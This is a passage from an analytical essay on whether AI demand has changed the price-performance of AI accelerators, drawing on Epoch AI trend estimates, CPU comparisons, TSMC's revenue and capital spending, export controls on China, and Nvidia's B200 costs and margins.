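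Those who expect AI demand to lower costs can reply, as Nesov did, that the expansion of 2022–2030 has not had time to do so. This is convincing for research on new nodes but less so for learning in factories. Irwin and Klenow detected such learning in quarterly data on products that lasted three to five years, and the wartime study found it in monthly data. If making more HBM and more packages lowers their cost, part of the effect should already have occurred.

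The effect of production volume on cost could still be hard to see, because outsiders mostly observe prices. When demand exceeds supply, a manufacturer whose costs are falling can hold its price and earn a higher margin. The most useful data would be quarterly yields, manufacturing costs and units made for each generation of HBM and each type of advanced package. Researchers could then check whether a generation with twice the output of its predecessor cost less to make at the same age.

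Researchers could also compare products that depend on AI to different degrees. Ordinary DRAM uses much of the same technology as HBM but has many other buyers. The surge in AI orders should have made HBM's costs improve faster relative to ordinary DRAM's if costs depend on each product's own production volume, but not if they depend on time. Prices would be a poor substitute for costs here too, since memory makers that move capacity to HBM can create a shortage of ordinary DRAM.

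A plateau in AI orders would be an even better test. Suppose output has grown 2.5-fold a year for long enough that costs are falling by 26% a year, and then annual output stops growing. At the same learning rate of 20% per doubling, Wright's law implies that costs would fall by 14% in the first flat year, 10% in the second and 5% in the fifth. Under the time rule, they would keep falling by 26% a year.

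## Did price-performance improve faster once AI demand arrived?

If chip supply does not respond to AI demand, price-performance should have stayed on its old trend when AI purchases surged. The surge was steepest in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so if demand had an effect, the trend should have changed after 2022. Such a change is hard to detect because researchers have changed which chips, number formats and prices they count, and some of these choices shift the measured growth rate by ten percentage points or more.

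### A slowdown came first

In the 2010s people worried that price-performance was improving more slowly. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that the price-performance of the cheapest GPUs was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15–26% a year. Over the previous quarter century, computing per dollar had grown tenfold every four years, or 78% a year. The GPU estimate used launch prices and theoretical FP32 speeds. Scores and current prices from the benchmarking site PassMark gave a similar rate, so the choice of price made little difference.

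In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, Grace (2017) found that price-performance improvement seemed to have slowed, but called the result tentative. The data contained many conflicting numbers, and AI Impacts warned that the remaining errors probably favoured believable results, because the researchers had looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable. Still, the apparent slowdown was large, and AI developers were buying few chips at the time, so the pace of improvement can evidently change for reasons unrelated to AI demand.

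In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI analysed a much larger sample, 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, it doubled every 2.07 years. For the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar each month, it doubled every 2.95 years.

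The faster rate for AI chips is weak evidence of an early effect of demand. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suggested that AI laboratories had started spending more on top GPUs, which would raise the rate in this sample even if no chip improved any faster. The interval for the 26 AI chips, 1.54 to 3.13 years, also includes the rate for all 470.

Epoch AI has since published several other rates. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the rate for leading chips, and Epoch AI's long-run figure before its 2026 analysis was 37% a year. For the leading-chip series, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the cost of the server and its connections. The 2026 analysis instead covers chips that people bought.

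| Source | Period | Sample | Number format | Price basis | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | About 2011–2017 | Cheapest GPUs | FP32 | Launch price | 15–26% |
| AI Impacts | To early 2017 | GPUs near the top of PassMark's value ranking | PassMark score | Price at the time | 21% |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs | FP32 | Prices from two older datasets | 33% |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 26 GPUs used for AI | FP32 | Same | 40% |
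| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 57 best-value GPUs | FP32 | Same | 26% |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 91 GPUs | FP16 | Same | 35% |
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | Long run | Leading datacenter GPUs | Not specified | Launch price, with a share of the server | 37% |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 24 accelerators, weighted by spending | Bit-operations | Purchase price or procurement cost | 49% |

The first and last rows differ in every column, so the roughly two- to threefold gap between their rates of progress does not by itself show that progress sped up.

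### What buyers have got since 2023

For each quarter, Epoch AI calculated:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × units sold)**

The sums include every type of chip sold in the quarter, so the chips that attract the most spending count most. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. A fitted exponential trend shows 49% annual growth, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, annual growth was 45%.

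Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Price-performance therefore improved most slowly when purchases were growing fastest. This is weak evidence that demand didn't speed up improvement, because new chips take years to design. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release, and had probably started work on it before the boom.

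Spurts also make short trends unreliable. Suppose a new generation doubles price-performance every two years, a true growth rate of 41% a year, and buyers switch to it immediately. Over 2.75 years, the length of Epoch AI's series, growth measured from start to finish would be 29% a year if the period included one switch and 66% if it included two. Real buyers switch gradually, which reduces the effect, but the 2023–2025 series still contains only one big switch.

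### Bit-operations and the P100

Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000 trillion, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Halving the number of bits therefore raises the score only if it more than doubles the speed.

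On this measure, the GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. It costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. The result depends heavily on what counts as performance. The table applies the same price ratio to other measures, mostly using the speeds of the two chips in Epoch AI's hardware data:

| Measure of performance | Speed gain | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
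|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 9-fold | 1.6-fold | 5% |
| 16-bit operations | 130-fold | 24-fold | 40% |
| Bit-operations | 200-fold | 37-fold | 47% |
| Operations in each chip's shortest floating-point format | 800-fold | 145-fold | 70% |

The FP32 row can be badly misleading because AI developers rarely use FP32 circuits now and Nvidia has focused on other circuits. Our World in Data still uses FP32 in *GPU computational performance per dollar*, but warns that modern AI training usually runs faster in shorter formats. The 40% for 16-bit operations is close to the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16 speed per dollar across Nvidia's datacenter GPUs.

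The bit-operations rate is higher than the 16-bit rate because of the GB300's shorter number formats. The GB300 has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200 but scores 32% higher per dollar, probably because of its 4-bit circuits. These would have to run about six times as fast as the 16-bit circuits to produce the 200-fold figure, since a fourfold speedup would not have raised the score. The last row depends on this explanation being correct.

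### Refitting the 49%

Epoch AI published its spending and price-performance estimates for each chip and quarter, so the trend can be refitted under other assumptions:

| Version of the 2023–2025 trend | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| As published | 49% |
| H100 kept at its 2023 price throughout | 49% |
| Only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 | 48% |
| GB300 credited only with its 16-bit speed | 40% |
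| The same Nvidia chips, with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed | 36% |
| First quarter compared with last, with no fitted line | 40% |

Launch prices matter little here. Epoch AI lowered its price for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but by 2025 buyers were spending much less on H100s. Epoch AI kept a single price for each of the other chips, so its data can't show how later discounts on them would affect the result.

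The trend is almost the same for Nvidia's chips alone as it is with Google's and Amazon's chips included. Those chips could have inflated the trend because Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, with no designer's margin comparable to Nvidia's. This difference in pricing affects the level of price-performance much more than its growth.

The number format has a larger effect. Counting only the GB300's 16-bit speed lowers the 49% rate by about nine percentage points, which is most of the gap between it and the earlier 37%. The method used to calculate the rate matters about as much. A fitted line gives a higher rate than a comparison of the first and last quarters because price-performance stayed flat for a long time and then rose steeply.

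Average price-performance weighted by purchases can also rise when buyers switch to different chips, even if no new chips are released. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e, priced at Google's procurement cost, offered almost six times the H100's performance per dollar but accounted for under 3% of spending. If half of all spending had gone to it and the rest had been divided as before, average price-performance would have been about 1.7 times as high.

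Comparing Nvidia's flagships at their release dates avoids this problem. Epoch AI's figures imply that price-performance in bit-operations rose about 13-fold from the P100 in 2016 to the H100 in 2022, or 49% a year. From the H100 to the GB300 in 2025, it rose 2.9-fold, or 44% a year. Improvement therefore did not speed up in the second period, and its rate falls to about 25% a year when measured in 16-bit operations.

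But the result reverses with a later starting point. In early 2023 the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. That is about 11% a year, so growth measured from the A100 quadruples after the H100. Starting with the P100 makes the earlier period look better because it includes the gain from Tensor Cores, which arrived just after that chip. With so few generations, one unusually good or bad chip can determine the result.

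The rate is lower still for whole systems. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware costs doubled each year. That implies performance per dollar grew about 25% a year, though both rates are rounded and a small change in either would move the result by several percentage points.

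### General-purpose processors as a control

Something other than AI demand might also have changed the trend, such as a general slowdown in chip manufacturing. General-purpose processors (CPUs) are a rough control because they rely on the same manufacturing technology, but AI developers spend much less on them.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, estimated CPU price-performance from an industry-standard set of benchmarks called SPEC, and GPU price-performance from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 470 chips. They allowed the trend to change in 2015. Some SPEC benchmarks measure how quickly a processor finishes one task, and others measure throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time. Throughput is the fairer comparison with a GPU, which does many calculations at once. Converted from their logarithmic rates, the annual gains in performance per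 dollar were:

| Processors | Up to 2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of all four benchmarks | 23% | 3% |
| CPUs, average of the two throughput benchmarks | 28% | 11% |
| GPUs, FP32 | 39% | 21% |

The CPU rates begin in 2005 and the GPU rates in 2006. Improvement slowed sharply for both after 2015. Relative to CPU throughput, GPUs gained about 8% a year both before and after 2015. There is therefore no sign in these figures that AI demand had begun to speed up GPU progress in particular. A shared cause, such as slower progress in manufacturing, would explain the pattern well. But FP32 speeds leave out Tensor Cores, the main change Nvidia made for AI in those years, so this comparison would miss much of any effect AI demand had on chip design.

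In the table, the 21% growth rate for 2015–2022 is based on FP32, while Epoch AI's 49% since 2023 is based on bit-operations. A forecaster who joined the two would see growth more than double just as AI demand arrived, but most of that jump could come from the change in measure.

CPUs are also an imperfect control. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing rose after 2015 on one benchmark of single floating-point tasks. They suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have contributed. In addition, the SPEC results come mostly from high-end servers, not phones or personal computers.

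A different CPU benchmark also shows slow progress. Bergal, in *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, found that the price-performance of the best-value CPUs improved by about 16% a year between 2006 and 2020. A straight line fitted the data about as well as an exponential curve, and linear growth would mean smaller percentage gains each year.

The largest gap in the control is that both CPU price series end before the purchases of 2023. ITdaily's *Average CPU performance falls for the first time in 20 years* reports that the top PassMark score for desktop processors had not risen since 2023. If AI money had already sped up manufacturing for everyone, CPUs should have benefited too, and the stalled score is weak evidence that they had not. But the score doesn't account for price, and designers can use better manufacturing to save power or cut costs instead of raising the top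 speed.

### How large a bend would be visible

Epoch AI's confidence interval extends down to 36% a year, so it just includes the earlier rate of 37%. With an interval that wide, the measured rate would have to exceed about 50% to rule out the earlier rate. Because the GB300's shorter formats add about nine points, the published measure would have to reach roughly 60% to show that 16-bit price-performance had also accelerated. At that rate, price-performance would double every 1.5 years, compared with every 2.2 years at the earlier rate. This threshold is probably too low, because twelve quarters with one major changeover provide less information than twelve independent measurements would.

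The speedup that Wright's law predicts depends on the learning rate. Suppose price-performance had been growing at 37% a year when a boom like the one in the previous section began, and annual output started growing 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. If the whole accelerator became 20% cheaper to make with each doubling of cumulative output, and sellers passed on the savings, price-performance growth would average about 54% a year over the first three years. At the 7% learning rate found in wartime contract prices, it would average about 42%. The larger effect would probably be detectable in the data, at least for 16-bit operations, but the smaller one would not. Neither calculation includes AI-funded research on new process nodes, which would have come too late to affect chips sold by 2025.

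The data show no clear change in the growth rate. Growth at constant precision was between 36% and 40% a year in the refitted trends, close to the earlier long-run rate. This is evidence against AI demand having brought buyers a large, immediate gain, but a gain of five percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

A stable trend could mean that chip progress is independent of AI demand, or that AI demand offset a slowdown. Suppose that without AI money, growth would have slowed from 37% to 25% a year because on-chip memory had almost stopped shrinking and each new node took more research. If AI money added 12 percentage points, the measured rate would still be 37%. Bloom and colleagues' equation has the same implication, because in it steady progress requires research effort to keep growing.

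The slowdown in CPUs, which depend less on AI buyers, makes it more plausible that AI demand offset a slowdown in AI hardware. But CPUs also benefit much less from matrix circuits and short number formats, and that alone could explain the difference. How much progress would have slowed without AI depends partly on how much of the chip industry's research and factory construction AI buyers now fund, which price data don't measure.

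## Who now pays for leading-edge manufacturing

Chip progress can be independent of AI demand only if other customers would pay for the next process nodes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so its accounts are the best place to check this.

### Phones and high-performance computing

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2019 was $9.40 billion, about half from smartphones and about 30% from high-performance computing (HPC) (TSMC, 2019). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $46.72 billion, with 68% from HPC and 21% from smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The figures for the quarters in between come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and later calls. The dollar amount for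 each platform is total revenue multiplied by the platform's share.

| Quarter | Revenue | HPC | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 57% ($18.9 billion) | 30% ($9.9 billion) |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 55% ($18.5 billion) | 32% ($10.8 billion) |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 61% ($21.9 billion) | 26% ($9.3 billion) |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% ($26.5 billion) | 22% ($8.8 billion) |
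| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68% ($31.8 billion) | 21% ($9.8 billion) |

Phone makers spent about as much with TSMC in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and slightly more than all of TSMC's customers combined spent in the third quarter of 2019. But high-performance computing (HPC) accounted for about 95% of TSMC's revenue growth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

TSMC's HPC category covers processors for personal computers, game consoles and ordinary servers as well as AI accelerators, so not all HPC revenue comes from AI. *Sold Out* (aicentral, 2026) describes HPC as the segment built on AI accelerators and reports that it made up 66% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The 66% is correct, but it is a share of total revenue, which includes packaging, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

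AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while high-performance computing as a whole brought in 58%. At 18%, accelerators would have earned TSMC about $22 billion that year, compared with $35 billion from smartphones. The accelerator share understates AI demand because AI datacenters also need networking chips and ordinary processors. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that some of the demand the company calls non-AI is related to AI.

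The accelerators' share has probably risen since, but TSMC has not published a newer figure. If they brought in 18% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or about $6 billion, and then grew only as fast as the rest of HPC, their share a year later would have been about 21%. If they instead accounted for all of HPC's growth, it would have been about 40%. Even in the second case, AI accelerators would have brought in less than half of TSMC's revenue in late 2026.

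That may not last. In January TSMC forecast that from 2024 to 2029 its accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year and its total revenue by about 25% a year. At those rates, accelerators would rise from 18% of revenue in 2025 to roughly 45% in 2029. In July, Wei said AI growth was stronger than the January forecast but declined to give a number.

### Who uses the wafers, the memory and the packaging

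The revenue figures combine products that depend on AI to very different degrees. Epoch AI estimated how much of three inputs the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025:

| Input | Estimated supply for 2025 chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
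| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

Epoch AI estimated these shares from chip sales. It used each chip's size, yield and memory to calculate how many wafers, memory stacks and packages the sales required, then divided by the world's supply of each. It used supply from an earlier period, since a factory makes the logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The companies disclose few of these inputs. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out unfinished chips at Google and Amazon.

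The 12% is fairly consistent with TSMC's high-teens percentage once advanced packaging is added. The 3- and 5-nanometre nodes brought in 60% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, and 12% of that is about 7%. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of total revenue, most of it probably from AI chips.

AI buyers therefore pay for almost all production of two inputs and a small part of the third. If they had bought nothing in 2025, TSMC would have lost about an eighth of its orders for advanced logic wafers and had almost no use for its CoWoS lines. CoWoS capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and no other customer would have paid for that expansion.

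Forecasts that ignore AI demand will therefore be more wrong about the cost of memory and packaging than about transistor density. Learning by doing in memory factories widens this difference, because manufacturers now get most of their experience making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from AI orders.

AI chips used only about an eighth of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Their designers could therefore have doubled output without new logic factories by taking another eighth from makers of phones and computers, provided they could get enough memory and packaging. Epoch AI therefore concludes that memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production that year. By 2026, advanced logic was also scarce.

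### The first customers on each node

A new node is most expensive when production starts, because yields are low and the machines are new. The first customer pays for much of the early learning, and until recently that customer was usually a phone maker.

Apple was the first large customer for the 3-nanometre node, with an iPhone processor in 2023. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025, TSMC's revenue from a third version of the node came from Apple's phone and computer processors. AI accelerators moved to 3 nanometres later than phones. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's sixth TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 all used versions of the 5-nanometre node in 2025, and only AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh TPU used 3 nanometres. AI developers were therefore using nodes that demand for phones had already helped to make reliable.

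The pattern is less clear at 2 nanometres. TSMC began volume production in late 2025 and reports strong demand from both phones and HPC, but has not named the first customers. AMD announced in 2025 that one of its server processors was the first HPC product to reach test silicon on the node. This suggests earlier interest from datacenters, but the chip is a general-purpose processor, not an AI accelerator.

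A16, a variant of the 2-nanometre family, has the clearest example of a manufacturing feature developed for datacenters. Chips normally carry their power and signal wiring on the same side of the silicon, where the wires compete for space. A16 moves the power wiring to the back, which helps large chips that draw a lot of current. TSMC recommends it for particular HPC products. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) describes the feature as built for HPC and AI accelerators. It reports that Wei expects some accelerators to adopt it but sees no need for it in phones such as the iPhone.

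Even so, TSMC is not developing its main nodes for AI alone. In October 2026 it expected A16 to be ready in the second half of the year, as it had in January, though production volume will depend on when customers launch products. A14, the next full node, is due in 2028 and has interest from both phone and AI customers. TSMC plans to add the power supply on the back only in A12, a variant due in 2029. AI demand has given TSMC a reason to offer an additional version of a node, while phones still have a version without the power supply on the back.

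### More factories or a better node

TSMC spent $167 billion on factories and equipment from 2021 to 2025, and $30 billion on research and development. Most of this money therefore went to expanding production capacity, and much less to designing the next node.

| Period | Capital spending per year |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 (average) | $33 billion |
| 2023 | $30 billion |
| 2024 | $30 billion |
| 2025 | $41 billion |
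| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion |

These figures support the independence argument in one respect. TSMC's capital spending was already more than $30 billion a year before ChatGPT came out, when phones and ordinary computers supplied most of its business. That was nearly half of its revenue, compared with about a third in 2025 and 2026. The earlier share is based on annual revenue of about $70 billion, estimated from the third-quarter sales reported by TSMC (2021) and TSMC (2022).

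By contrast, the increase since 2024 is mainly due to AI, according to Wei. When an analyst asked in July 2026 whether the higher budget came from cloud AI, AI on devices or more expensive equipment, he said everything was related to AI. He later added that inflation in equipment prices was a secondary reason. Of the 2026 budget, 70–80% is for advanced process technologies, and 10–20% for packaging, testing, masks and similar items.

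Most of this money is going towards more output on TSMC's existing nodes. The company is adding three 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. It has brought forward its second Arizona factory and now expects volume production there to begin in the second half of 2027. Another $100 billion for Arizona will pay for packaging and for factories at 2 nanometres and below. Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

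Research spending has grown more slowly. TSMC doesn't give a quarterly research figure in its calls, but the gap between its gross and operating margins gives its operating expenses, which include research. These rose 22%, from about $2.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, using the margins in TSMC (2025), to about $3.6 billion a year later. Over the same period, revenue rose 41% and the annual capital budget rose by about half. Still, if research spending grew in line with operating expenses, it grew much faster than the rate that Bloom and colleagues found had kept density doubling in the past, which was 7% a year above the growth in graduate pay.

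The additional money hasn't brought the next node forward. TSMC announced in 2025 that A14 would enter volume production in 2028, and the date was still 2028 in October 2026. Wei said in July that a technology like A14 takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to high volume, and that "There are no shortcuts." A14's development must have begun between about 2021 and 2023, so its timetable is poor evidence of whether AI money can speed up later nodes.

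A14 is also a modest step. TSMC promises close to 20% more density than its 2-nanometre node, which entered production in late 2025. That is roughly 6–10% growth a year over two to three years. Moore's law would require density to at least double in that time if chips stayed the same size. A14 should also use 25–30% less power at the same speed, which matters a great deal to datacenters, but it offers no evidence that record spending will restore the old pace of transistor scaling.

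Spending on factories can still fund research at the companies that sell the equipment. If two-thirds of TSMC's capital spending goes to toolmakers, and they put 15% of their sales into research, then TSMC's 2024 capital spending of $30 billion would fund $3 billion of research, and a budget of $62 billion would fund $6.2 billion. The $3.2 billion difference is more than half of TSMC's own average research spending. An AI boom that seems only to be adding factories may therefore also be funding research into the chipmaking tools of the 2030s. If TSMC stopped building, toolmakers would immediately lose sales and have less to spend on that research.

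ASML's latest EUV machines, which have finer optics, are available, but TSMC has held back because of their cost. Wei called them very good tools and said TSMC was working with ASML to make them more suitable for manufacturing. With a gross margin of 66%, TSMC could afford them, but it has apparently judged that they are not yet worth the price, as Moore would have expected in 1965.

### China under export controls

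China has strong demand and generous public funding but lacks the best lithography machines. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to Chinese chipmakers, and American controls since 2022 have also restricted other advanced equipment. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made a 7-nanometre-class processor for a phone that Huawei released in 2023. It used older lithography machines, which can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. TSMC had begun production at 7 nanometres with the same kind of machine in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

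In late 2025 Huawei released a phone processor made on a newer SMIC process. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, judged the process to be an advance on SMIC's earlier one but substantially less dense than the 5-nanometre nodes of TSMC and Samsung. By the start of 2026 Chinese manufacturers had got somewhat further with the older machines than TSMC had before it switched to EUV, but they had not caught up with the 5-nanometre node that TSMC had been using for volume production since 2020.

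This counts against any model in which progress depends only on how much companies and governments spend. A dollar of research buys less in China than in Taiwan, because TSMC can also use the results of decades of work at ASML and its suppliers. A chipmaker can work around a missing machine for a node or so, at higher cost and with lower yields, but after that somebody has to develop the machine.

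China's experience is equally hard to reconcile with the view that transistor density rises on a fixed schedule wherever people make chips. But it does not isolate the effect of demand, because export controls took away tools and services while giving Chinese customers a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, and SMIC could copy approaches that others had already shown to work. It also provides little evidence about what additional AI money would achieve for TSMC, which can buy every machine on the market.

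### If AI spending stalled

AI developers might stop raising their budgets because capital became expensive or because they chose to slow down. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at eToro, says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that either would quickly affect chipmakers. Their sales would fall, but whether they kept introducing new nodes would depend on how much their remaining customers could fund.

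TSMC's accounts for 2025 give a rough answer. Its revenue was $122 billion. Without AI accelerators it would have been about $100 billion, and without any HPC at all, about $51 billion:

| 2025 revenue from | Amount | Research at $6 billion a year | Capital spending at $30 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except AI accelerators | $100 billion | 6% of revenue | 30% of revenue |
| Everything except HPC | $51 billion | 12% of revenue | 59% of revenue |

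The $6 billion is TSMC's average annual research spending from 2021 to 2025, and the $30 billion is its annual capital spending in 2023 and 2024. In the upper row, TSMC could comfortably pay for both, since it spent a larger share of revenue on factories in 2021 and 2022. In the lower row, the budget would be very tight, but that row is too pessimistic because it removes personal computers, consoles and ordinary servers along with AI. The remaining customers could not fund a budget of $60–64 billion, but they wouldn't need to, because much of that budget pays for capacity to make AI chips.

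A recent downturn is some evidence for this. In the third quarter of 2023, TSMC (2023) reported revenue 14.6% lower than a year earlier. It still kept capital spending at about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, and its 2-nanometre node entered production in 2025, as planned. But the downturn was short, and TSMC could see AI orders coming before it ended.

Paying for one more node is easier than paying for steadily more research. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, nominal research spending has to grow by about 10% a year if graduate pay rises by 3%. Suppose TSMC now spends $8 billion a year on research, which is plausible because its operating expenses were about $11 billion in 2025. After ten years of 10% growth, it would spend about $21 billion a year, or 21% of its revenue excluding accelerators if that revenue stayed at $100 billion. TSMC could probably afford this for a decade, with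 much lower profits, but it could not keep raising the share indefinitely.

The toolmakers are more exposed. Under the assumptions above, a fall in TSMC's capital spending from $62 billion to $30 billion would cut the toolmakers' research from $6.2 billion to $3 billion. Total research spending, including TSMC's own $8 billion, would fall by about 23%, and in Bloom and colleagues' equation, growth in transistor density would immediately fall by the same proportion. Toolmakers would presumably cut research by a smaller percentage than their sales fell, so the real effect would be smaller. It would also take years to reach finished chips.

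For the research to keep growing, some customers would have to buy more. Phone makers are the largest candidates. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 11% in 2025, roughly the necessary rate, but barely grew the following year. Revenue from car chips is growing faster, but from a very small base. It made up 5% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or about $6 billion, so even 34% growth that year added less than $2 billion. Carmakers also adopt new nodes late. TSMC finished qualifying a 3-nanometre process for cars in 2025, two years after the first 3-nanometre phones. Carmakers' orders can therefore extend a node's useful life but do little to pay for its introduction.

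Phone and PC makers might do better if AI demand stalled than they have during the boom. TSMC says rising component prices are hurting consumer markets, and AI demand for memory is one reason those prices have risen. If AI buyers withdrew, cheaper memory could help phone and PC makers sell more devices, and they could get wafers that are now used for AI chips. They would therefore probably spend more without AI demand than they have recently.

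AI buyers take more than 90% of HBM and CoWoS. If AI demand stalled, memory makers could move some of their equipment back to ordinary DRAM, and DRAM research would continue to help HBM, but manufacturers would have little reason to develop the next generation of HBM or CoWoS on schedule. Orders from phone and computer makers could keep transistors shrinking for years while the rest of the accelerator improved much more slowly.

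## How AI demand changes the price and quantity of accelerators

AI demand could change the price of an accelerator within months, even if every process node arrived on schedule. Manufacturers, however, need years to build a factory for the memory that accelerators use. When orders grow faster than output, buyers compete for a nearly fixed number of chips, and the price rises until enough buyers drop out. The cost of making the chip has little influence on that price.

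The size of the price increase depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose AI developers want 50% more computing at the current price, but manufacturers can supply only 10% more. With an elasticity of 1, the price has to rise by 36%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it has to rise by 86%. Because the chip's performance hasn't changed, FLOP/s per dollar falls by 27% in the first case and by 46% in the second. A surge in demand therefore makes price-performance worse at first, even if it later makes chips cheaper by paying for research and giving manufacturers more experience.

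China is an extreme case because export controls block most of the supply. A rack of Nvidia's B300 accelerators that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Part of the difference presumably pays smugglers for their risk, but Nvidia's manufacturing cost is the same wherever the rack is sold.

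### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, costs about $6,400 to make. It sells for $30,000–40,000, so Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is roughly 79–84%.

The processor is a small part of the cost of making a B200. Each B200 contains two dies of about 800 square millimetres. TSMC charges an estimated $17,000 for a wafer, which has room for about 64 dies of that size. If 60% of the dies work, two good ones cost about $900. The 192 gigabytes of HBM, at about $15 per gigabyte, cost about $2,900, nearly half of the total.

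Most of the rest pays for packaging and for packages that fail. When a finished package fails its test, the manufacturer loses the dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI estimates that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 80%, failures add about $900 to the cost of each good chip, as much as the dies. Raising that share to 95% would save about $740 per chip, or 12% of the manufacturing cost. Factories make this kind of gain with experience, but even if Nvidia passed all of it on to buyers, a $35,000 price would fall by only 2%.

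Epoch AI had to estimate most of these inputs because Nvidia and its suppliers don't publish them. The packaging cost is especially uncertain, since it comes from dividing TSMC's packaging revenue among its customers. The estimate also leaves out research and software costs. Nvidia's company-wide margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). This is lower than its margin on the chip, probably because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems with lower margins.

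### What a lower margin would do

The definition of gross margin gives the price directly:

**price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

At a margin of 80%, a chip's price is five times its manufacturing cost, and at 50% it is twice the cost. If competition pushed Nvidia's margin on a chip that costs $6,400 to make from 80% to 50%, the price would fall from $32,000 to $12,800, and buyers would get 2.5 times as many FLOP/s per dollar with no improvement in the technology. At the long-run trend of 37% a year, the same gain takes about three years.

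A seller can give up that margin only once. If the margin fell over five years, the fall would raise price-performance by about 20% a year, and an underlying trend of 37% a year would look like 64%. A forecaster who extrapolated the 64% for another five years would overestimate price-performance by a factor of 2.5.

Google and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, have designed their own AI chips, which could put pressure on Nvidia's margin. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter after October 2026. This would help buyers only if it came from lower prices. If Nvidia's costs stayed the same, prices would be about 12% lower. But the company links the decline to the rollout of its new Rubin systems, which suggests that its costs have risen instead.

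### Memory became most of the cost

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The share spent on logic dies, which TSMC makes on its 3- to 5-nanometre nodes, went from 14% to 13%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

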